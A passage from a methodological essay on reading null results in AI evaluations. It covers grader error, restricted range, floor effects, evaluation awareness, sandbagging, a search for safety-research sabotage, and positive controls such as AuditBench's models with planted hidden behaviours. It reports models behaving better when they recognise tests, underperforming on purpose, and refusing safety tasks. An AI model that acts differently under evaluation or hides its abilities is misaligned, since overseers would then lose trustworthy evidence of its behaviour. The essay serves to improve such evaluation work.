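M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models do better on particular tasks, S is the same for particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but does not change S/n_s, so even infinitely many tasks would add at most 0.097 to the reliability of any of these rankings. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. If the true correlation between that benchmark and a perfectly measured property were 0.4, the observed correlation would be about 0.15, and detecting it would take roughly 330 models.

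These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web at 0.15, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Errors by the grader

In many evaluations, a second language model decides which responses are failures. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these determine the reported rate:

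flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

The last term is the same for both conditions, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

In the monitoring example, suppose the notice raises misbehaviour from 6% to 10%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. J is 0.65, so the true rise of 4 points appears as a rise of 2.6 points in the flagged rate, from 8.9% to 11.5%. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,120 scenarios per condition, compared with 720 for a perfect grader. The problem is worse for an equivalence test on the flagged rates, because a margin of 4 points would allow a true rise of up to 6.2 points.

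Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares with more efficient methods:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J.

To use it, the evaluator needs people to label some responses, so that sensitivity and specificity can be estimated. If they label m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ failures, and the grader judges n others, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

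[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the flagged rate, θ the true rate, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. With a true rate of 6%, 200 labelled acceptable responses and 50 labelled failures, the 95% interval is about ±4.5 points even if the grader judges unlimited responses. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take at least 3,800 labelled acceptable responses. Most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, because most responses are acceptable.

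Dividing by J corrects a difference between two conditions. This enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the interval represents the uncertainty more accurately, but the effect is no easier to detect.

All of this assumes the grader is equally accurate in both conditions. If the model's misbehavior is subtler in the condition that appears unmonitored, the grader's sensitivity there might fall from 70% to 44%. The flagged rate would then be 8.9% in both conditions, and the 4-point rise would disappear.

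A grader that is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

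Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the grader's scores only to reduce noise. The estimated gap on the biology questions was in the right direction, although its size was 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and making a weaker claim when the values are low or far apart.

When a grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the true failure rate from its results. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect reported none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for a flagged rate of zero is zero or below. An evaluator who has a measurement of the grader's sensitivity on similar failures can still divide the upper bound on the flagged rate by that sensitivity. For zero flags in 520 responses,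 a sensitivity of 0.2 raises the upper bound on the true failure rate from 0.57% to 2.9%.

### Restricted range

A correlation also depends on how much the tested models differ. If it is r across all models, and the evaluator tests a group in which the first variable has u times its usual standard deviation, the expected correlation is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided the relationship is linear with constant scatter. For a correlation of 0.4 and a group of frontier models with half the usual spread in capability, this gives 0.21, which takes about 170 models to detect. The developer's choice of which models to release can narrow the range further.

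A narrower range also lowers reliability, because the errors stay the same size while the true differences shrink. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 across all models, its reliability falls to 0.69 in a group whose true scores have half the standard deviation. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise re-estimating reliability whenever the set of models changes.

The best sample depends on the question. *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* points out that similar participants make an average effect easier to detect, while varied participants make correlations across individuals easier to detect. Ten similar models chosen to measure the average effect of a notice are therefore unlikely to reveal which model traits predict the size of that effect.

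### Floors and ceilings

Range is also limited when a test is so easy or so hard that nearly all scores sit at one end of the scale. Suppose an intervention doubles the odds of success. If the success rate was 50%, it rises to 67%, and an evaluator needs about 130 attempts per condition to detect the change with 80% power. If it was 95%, it rises only to 97.4%, and the evaluator needs about 960 attempts per condition. If it was 5%, it rises to 9.5%, and the evaluator needs about 510.

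*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. A tie on a saturated benchmark is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

*SimGuide* (2026), a study of how to describe users' preferences to AI planning agents, shows how the same test loses sensitivity as models improve. It made five comparisons between kinds of description. All five showed a difference with Llama 3.3 70B, but only three did with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored perfectly on most tasks in several conditions. A researcher who had tested only Claude could have concluded that the choice of description hardly matters.

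The obvious remedy for a ceiling effect is to add harder questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead compares the quality of correct solutions to questions that the strongest models all answer correctly. The advantage of judging solutions in pairs shrinks when saturated questions are defined more strictly, partly because stricter definitions exclude questions that weaker models fail.

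### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

A floor effect limits a null result that matters for AI safety policy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the staff assessing the results didn't know which group each person was in.

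The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which gave about 90% power with 75 people per group. The core tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling (a completion rate of about 17%). Repeating the calculation with the trial's own test, a one-sided Fisher's exact test, lowers these to roughly 24% and 58%. For 80% power, the completion rate with models would have needed to be roughly 22%, more than three times the rate without them.

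The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7. The data therefore count against a very large benefit but are compatible with a doubling of the completion rate, which is about the ratio the researchers had planned for.

Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the ratio is above 1. (The primary endpoint's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The estimate assumes that the tasks are similar enough to pool, and the researchers chose to pool them after seeing the null result.

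They also measured how far people got, which can reveal differences even when almost no one finishes. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and the estimated probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across four tasks. People who reach a late step have also passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are far from independent. Still, the pattern suggests a benefit that counting completions was too coarse to show.

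According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That conclusion is defensible if "substantially" means more than about 2.6 times, but the trial set no such margin in advance. The result is not evidence that language models give novices no help, and it does not put a limit on what skilled users or newer models could do. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and the models are now more than a year old.

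### Answers that models share

A comparison can also come out null because the baseline contains much of the same information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model's internal states contain information about the correctness of its answers that other models' states do not. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states as it processes a question and predict whether a target model will answer correctly. One probe read the target's own states, and others read the states of different models given the same question.

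The researchers scored each probe by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a question the target answers correctly above one it gets wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across all questions, the target's own probe had no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that had learned to predict another model's success would usually predict the target's too.

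Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own probe had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but no significant advantage in mathematics. The table shows the AUC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. These results come from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. The factual columns show ranges over the three datasets, and MATH is one of the two mathematics datasets.

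| Target model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 to +0.022 | −0.009 |

The advantages are small, and nine of the twelve factual ones are statistically significant. The paper's summary figure of about 5% is the advantage as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC, not a gain of five points. Calculated from the published numbers, the AUC of the targets' own probes on the factual disagreements is only about 0.5 to 0.57, little better than guessing.

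It's debatable whether the questions where the two models disagree are a fair test. On those questions, the other model is right exactly when the target is wrong. The other model's probe learned from the full data, where the two models usually agree, so it partly learned to predict the other model's own success. On the disagreements, that part of its prediction tends to be wrong about the target. The target's probe can therefore do better because of the choice of questions, even if the target's own states contain nothing special.

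Ashuach and colleagues defend the subset by arguing that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the probes on other models got worse by more. This answers the objection that the questions are harder, but the handicap would also produce that larger drop. A cleaner test would be to check, on all the questions, whether a probe on both models' states predicts better than one on the other model's states alone.

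The null result in mathematics also calls for caution, partly because the second mathematics dataset, GSM1K, has only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models. The standard error of a single AUC is therefore at least about 0.04, which is larger than any of the advantages on factual questions. MATH is more informative, with over 2,500 disagreements per pair. Even with MATH, the study does not directly test whether the advantage differs between factual and mathematical questions, and claiming a difference requires that test.

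The original null result may be more useful to a company that wants to predict a model's errors. If the company's users ask a mix of questions similar to the evaluation's, a probe on another model would predict those errors about as well as a probe on the model itself.

### Checks for each problem

These problems compound. If the frontier models in the restricted-range example also took tests with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 within that group, the true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.14, and detecting it would take about 410 models. An evaluator should therefore run all of these checks before interpreting a null result, ideally in a pilot study:

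| Problem | Check | Remedy if the check fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low reliability | Correlate scores from two runs or two halves across the same models, with different scaffolds if the claim is about models | Add whichever of items, scaffolds or benchmarks contributes most noise |
| Grader error | Have people label flagged and unflagged responses from every model or condition, and add known failures if real ones are rare | Improve the grader, or correct the rates and report the wider interval |
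| Restricted range | Compare the spread of scores with the spread in a broader set of models | Add weaker, older or unreleased models |
| Floor or ceiling | Plot the scores, and recalculate power at the pilot's baseline rate | Change the difficulty, or score partial progress |
| Shared answers | Report how often the models agree item by item | Test whether the target's own information improves on the baseline's |

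## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so an evaluator can get a misleading null result even with an accurate grader and unlimited scenarios. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called *evaluation awareness*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share d of the scenarios it takes for real work, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of all scenarios, the evaluator measures a rate of (1 − r)d. More scenarios make that figure more precise but bring it no closer to d. Only the scenarios that pass for real work provide information about d, so the bound from zero failures has to use their number. For 520 scenarios without a failure, this gives:

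| Share recognised | Scenarios taken for real work | 95% upper bound on d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 520 | 0.57% |
| 36% | 333 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 26 | 10.9% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

The calculation assumes that the scenarios the model recognised as tests are otherwise like the rest. But the most tempting scenarios often look the most like tests, so the 26 that the model mistook for real work may have given it little reason to misbehave.

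Recognition can also hide a difference between two conditions. In the monitoring example, a model that thinks all 400 scenarios are tests has no reason to believe the notice that nobody is watching, so it may behave the same with or without it. Assuring the model that it is in real use may not help. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave several models this assurance and then asked them whether they were in an evaluation. The probability that a model answered "evaluation" ranged from 15% to 55%. The question may have raised suspicion, so these figures could overstate how often the models would suspect a test unprompted.

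### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This matters most for what Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* calls rule-out evaluations. In these, a low score is supposed to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but it supports that conclusion only if the model tried to do well.

The card includes a score that was too low for a more ordinary reason. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse on one long virology task because Anthropic had not used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic generally reported the highest score from versions with and without safeguards. Taking the highest score deals with refusals, but not with a model that underperforms on purpose in both versions.

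Detecting that a model recognizes a test may not be enough to detect sandbagging. *Eval awareness steering detects the test, not the sabotage* reports that in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an internal "I'm being evaluated" signal does not predict which items the model fails on purpose.

### Recognition that is stated, hidden or acted on

Evaluators can search a model's answers and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it is being tested. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and evaluators have to examine its internal activations to detect this. Even when a model says it is being tested, its behaviour may not change.

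Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of evaluation awareness in both the activations and the responses of six open models. They recorded each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in activations as a scale. In every model, this scale separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Some of that separation may reflect differences in topic and style between benchmark questions and chat messages. An automated judge found no stated awareness of being evaluated in at least 93.9% of the responses.

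Across prompts, the rank correlation between the internal measure and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 in every model. This is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated than it seems, because all the prompts came from one benchmark, which restricts the range, and nearly all the judge's scores were zero. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation (0.188), only about 5% of responses scored above zero. If each response is treated as a separate data point, even a perfect internal measure could reach only about 0.39.

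Neither measure shows whether recognition changes behaviour. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model states awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. To measure those effects, researchers have to increase or decrease a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes.

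### A search for research sabotage

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report a null result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) whose interpretation depends heavily on this question. They tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a coding assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the users and the tools' output. The tasks gave the assistant a chance to do safety work badly, for example when producing data to train a model out of self-preservation.

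The researchers did not confirm any cases of sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, and all the flagged ones they reviewed by hand were false alarms. But they had no confirmed examples of sabotage to tune the grader on, so nobody knows how much subtle sabotage it would miss. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the tasks. A refusal leaves no finished work to sabotage, so those trials provide little evidence about what the model would have done if it had agreed.

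The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. In many of these cases, the model mentioned the possibility only in passing, then did the task and treated the situation as real. If models mentioned every test they recognized, and recognizing a test always prevented sabotage, a 36.3% recognition rate would raise the upper bound on the sabotage rate after zero observed failures by only a little over half. Models may also recognize a test without saying so, which is the larger worry. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

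They also checked how realistic the simulation was. They took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and simulated the same kinds of task. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Sonnet 4.5 also rated the simulation as less test-like 74% of the time when compared with the original version of Petri, the open-source tool on which the simulation is built. These checks did not include GPT-5.

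The check succeeded for ordinary tasks, but the null result comes from the sabotage scenarios, which the models could still tell apart from real use. In their explanations, the models often mentioned that the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, which they mostly removed, from awareness caused by the task. They argue that awareness caused by the task does no harm if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. That is right in principle, since awareness biases a result only when it is more common in the test than in real use. But few models have so far retrained their own successors, so there is little real use to compare with the test.

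Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, or only after some other trigger. They also tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm. Their conclusion, "initial evidence" against a propensity to sabotage safety research, is about as strong as the design allows.

### Evidence that recognition hides misbehaviour

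Anthropic tried to make Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested by *steering* it, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report on the system card, reports that internal representations of concepts like "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. They were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model said significantly less often that it was being tested and, in some cases, misbehaved more. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that one would expect this if recognising the tests had been limiting the misbehaviour.

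Steering could also have increased misbehaviour in other ways, since a model that is less alert to suspicious content might be more careless. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites two findings that make this a serious concern: the directions used to suppress awareness overlap with those that represent a user's intentions, and unrelated steering vectors can have as much effect as ones built for the purpose. Strong steering can also damage a model's output, and Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B at some settings. A convincing experiment therefore has to compare suppression with equally strong steering in unrelated directions, and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

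There is also evidence that recognizing tests doesn't explain all of Sonnet 4.5's good results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model improved even in tests where it lacked the context to know it was being tested.

Steering is easier to judge when researchers know how the model behaves outside tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python type hints (labels for kinds of data) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model against awareness of being tested made it act as if it were deployed. This shows the method can work, although a deliberately trained habit may be easier to uncover than one that arose by itself.

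Other experiments edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with models trained to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In Hobbhahn's account, removing statements of awareness of being tested increased covert behaviour and inserting them reduced it, but neither change explained the whole effect of the training. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) restarted the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, an open model, just before and just after the sentence in which it stated this awareness. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the sentence itself changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

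Zhuang and Aranguri could not repeat this test on Qwen3-32B. When they restarted its reasoning before the sentence, it stated the same kind of awareness again in 66% of continuations. Most of the comparison was therefore between pieces of reasoning that both stated this awareness, which would push any difference towards zero.

They did find that the kind of awareness matters. On 55 harmful requests chosen because they drew the most statements about testing, Qwen3-32B refused 35% of the time when it stated no awareness, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought the user was testing its willingness to refuse. Inserting sentences of either kind into its reasoning moved compliance in the predicted direction for 10 of 11 sentences. (One passage in the results reverses the directions, but the paper's discussion supports this reading.) Halving the total rate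 of stated awareness may therefore change behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on which kind is left.

### A null result about awareness itself

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Aranguri and Bloom. They tested eight open models on 500 items from each of four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. In one experiment, a third of the way into the model's reasoning, they inserted a sentence about being evaluated and compared the answers with those after an unrelated sentence. In another, they removed the model's stated awareness of being evaluated and let it continue. They also compared answers to the same prompt when the model happened to state this awareness and when it didn't.

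*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that inserting statements of evaluation awareness had an effect of at most 0.06, measured by Cohen's ω, and removing them had an effect of at most 0.12. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Naturally occurring statements were associated with shifts of at most 3.7 percentage points.

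The pooled estimates are fairly precise. With eight models and 500 items each, a benchmark has up to 4,000 matched pairs. If 20% of answers differ within pairs, the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points for the pooled estimate and about ±3.9 for a single model. The pooled result can therefore rule out an average shift of several points among these models, but it constrains the shift in any one model much less.

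The average also hides differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety, while the others barely changed. On political questions, awareness moved GPT-OSS-120b 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that shifted became more noncommittal. These shifts partly cancelled out in the average.

A small shift in points isn't always a small effect, either. Most models rarely gave unsafe answers on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so awareness could make them only slightly safer. The comparisons of naturally occurring statements reached an ω of 0.31 even though the largest shift was 3.7 points, which can happen when a kind of answer is so rare that a small shift is large relative to its frequency.

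Inserting a sentence about evaluation at the start of the reasoning moved political answers 11.3 points towards noncommittal ones, but inserting it a third of the way in had almost no effect. The models may largely settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

Removing a model's statement that it is being tested may not stop it from recognising the test. Knecht and colleagues often needed many attempts to get reasoning without such a statement, and they frequently reached their limit of 20. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use more type hints in test-like contexts, then removed every detected statement of awareness from the reasoning. The gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary contexts was still 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Because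 the researchers had deliberately trained this behaviour, the experiment shows that unstated awareness can drive behaviour but does not measure how often it does so in ordinary models.

A second null result, from Jonnalagadda's own study (a single-author draft), seems better described as inconclusive, though many readers will probably take it as confirmation. In a first sample, refusals rose by 22 points more on prompts where a notice about evaluation made Qwen3 say it was aware of being evaluated. A preregistered repeat on new prompts found a difference of −2 points, with an interval from −17.5 to +13.9, which still allows a sizeable effect. The two estimates are only about 1.8 standard errors apart, so the repeat doesn't clearly contradict the original.

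These results are good evidence that inserting a sentence about testing partway through the reasoning has little effect on average in these eight models, but they are much weaker evidence that recognising a test has little effect.

### Effects that differ between models

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, steered three open reasoning models towards and away from awareness of being tested. The size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. Steering towards awareness made models more willing to carry out harmful tasks that were clearly hypothetical, possibly because nobody would be hurt.

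Jonnalagadda found that the same notice had opposite effects on two models. It told each model that it was in an evaluation and that safety researchers would review its response. On harmful requests where the notice did not lead the model to say it was being evaluated, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 34 points less often and Qwen3-235B refused 22 points more often. On a broader set of alignment tests, the changes were −6.7 points for Claude and +5.4 points for Qwen. The average of those two changes is less than a point from zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the notice did nothing.

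Jonnalagadda describes the other four models as unaffected. But for one of them, GPT-5.5, the summary *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* gives an interval of ±6.0 points around zero, which includes an effect as large as Qwen3's.

Models might also recognise a test from cues other than the notice. Apollo Research had published a set of prompts labelled as evaluations or as ordinary use. Across the two notice conditions, all six models refused more of the prompts labelled as evaluations, by 7.5 to 13.0 points, and five of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This result can't show that the models recognised a test, because the labels weren't randomly assigned and evaluation prompts may contain more dangerous requests or have a different format.

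Baek and colleagues suggest another way the bias could run in reverse. A model that recognises a safety test might misbehave because it expects researchers to find misbehaviour interesting. If recognising a test makes a model behave worse, a clean result is more reassuring than it looks, and a bad one is less alarming. An evaluator can't know the direction of the bias without measuring it in the model being tested.

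### What an evaluator can do

Evaluators can estimate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by varying how realistic the test is. Suppose the monitoring developer writes two versions of the scenarios, and the model recognises 80% of the first version as tests and 20% of the second. If realism affects behaviour only through recognition, the effect of recognition on misbehaviour is the difference between the two failure rates divided by 0.6, the difference in recognition. With 200 scenarios per version and a 6% failure rate in both, the interval for the difference in failure rates is ±4.7 points, so the interval for the effect of recognition is about ±7.8 points. If the second version had lowered recognition by only 10 points, the interval for the effect would be about ±47 points, and the equal failure rates would provide almost no information about it.

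Changing the task itself may be the best way to reduce evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario. Removing instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its situation also eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

Evaluators can also compare their tests with records of real use, as AISI did, or replay real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI did. The comparison should include the scenarios that produced the null result, not only ordinary tasks from the same simulation. A model that rarely says it is being tested may still be able to recognize the test. Ivanov, who develops tests intended to be hard to tell from real use, found that Petri's realism measures made models less likely to say they were being tested, but the models could still identify the transcripts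 as tests when asked.

For this reason, it is best to report several measures of recognition beside the null result, since each can miss something:

| Measure | What it can miss |
| --- | --- |
| How often the model states awareness, and whether its reasoning was visible | Recognition that it doesn't state |
| How probable it was that the model would state awareness | Recognition in models that have learned never to state it |
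| How well the model tells test transcripts from real ones when asked | Whether it noticed during the test itself |
| Internal signals of recognition | Whether the signal reflects recognition or merely topic and format |

Aranguri proposes the second measure in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*. It doesn't require waiting for the model to make a statement. The last measure requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for deception need this access because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely on outputs alone.

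If a model recognises tests too often, the evaluator may have to give up the claim. Anthropic did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage of the system card that Willison quotes on his blog. The model often said it was aware of being tested in all three families of extreme scenarios, including one designed to tempt it into blackmail. Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in similar real situations. Publishing the results with the recognition rates would have been more useful to outside readers, who could then have judged how little the test had established.

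## Checking that the evaluation could have found the effect, and reporting the result

A power calculation gives the chance of detecting an effect, assuming that the prompts bring out the behaviour, the grader recognises it and the code has no serious bugs. Evaluators can test all these assumptions at once by running the whole procedure on a *positive control*, a system known to have the property, and counting how often the procedure finds the property.

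### Positive controls

Evaluators usually make a positive control by training a copy of a model to show the behaviour. Researchers call such a copy a *model organism*. Evaluators can also insert known failures into transcripts, but that tests only the grader and the steps after it.

The controls should vary in strength, and at least one should have an effect close to the margin. Suppose the monitoring developer trains three copies that misbehave in 6% of scenarios without the notice and in 10%, 14% or 30% with it. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and each condition has 200 scenarios.

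| Misbehaviour with the notice | Detection rate expected from sample size alone | Detection rate with this grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% | 14% |
| 14% | 77% | 37% |
| 30% | Over 99% | 99% |

By testing the middle control, a developer would find that the evaluation misses most 8-point rises. They would not have learned this from the power calculation alone, and if they had tried only the strongest control, they would have concluded that the evaluation works.

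If a procedure finds the property with probability q, the chance of 20 detections in 20 independent runs is q²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861, so 20 detections in 20 runs show a detection rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. One miss in the 20 runs lowers the bound to 78%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the evaluator needs 59 detections without a miss. These bounds apply only to controls of the kind tested. An evaluator learns more about the behaviour in general from one run on each of 20 differently trained copies than from 20 runs on one copy, which measure how well the procedure catches that copy.

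Kaur says laboratories routinely build models of this sort but almost never report how often their procedure detects them. Without that rate, a reader cannot tell how much evidence a clean red-team result provides.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) published detection rates for an unusually large set of controls. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

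The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

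If an auditor with a 58% detection rate cleared a model, the result would favour "no hidden behaviour" by at most 2.4 to 1. With a 35.5% detection rate, the limit would be about 1.6 to 1. These figures may be too high, because the agent gets ten guesses, which give it many chances to be right, and a real auditor would have to decide whether any of the ten was worth acting on.

An average success rate can also hide a behaviour that the agent nearly always misses. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Five more runs on that model would probably all miss the behaviour, although the average rate would imply only an 11% chance of five misses. Giving the agent a tool that describes the model's internal activations in words raised its success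 on that model to 14 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention a smaller test from 2025 in which three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. With only four teams, however, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 25%.

### Whether a planted property resembles a natural one

A behaviour may be easier to detect in a model trained narrowly on it than in one that developed it during ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects detection. They trained models with about a billion parameters to show three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that most versions showed the quirk about equally often.

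Tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others. Versions in which the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data were often among the hardest to read, as were most versions that had learned it by imitating another model. Because the versions behaved alike, differences in how strongly they showed the quirk can't explain most of this variation. The study covers small models, harmless quirks and methods that need access to internals, so the results may differ for red-teaming by chat.

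*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a control should remain about as capable as the models it represents. If training has damaged it, the evaluator may detect the damage instead of the behaviour. A control may also not try to behave well when it recognises a test. Its detection rate will then overstate the chance of catching a model that does try.

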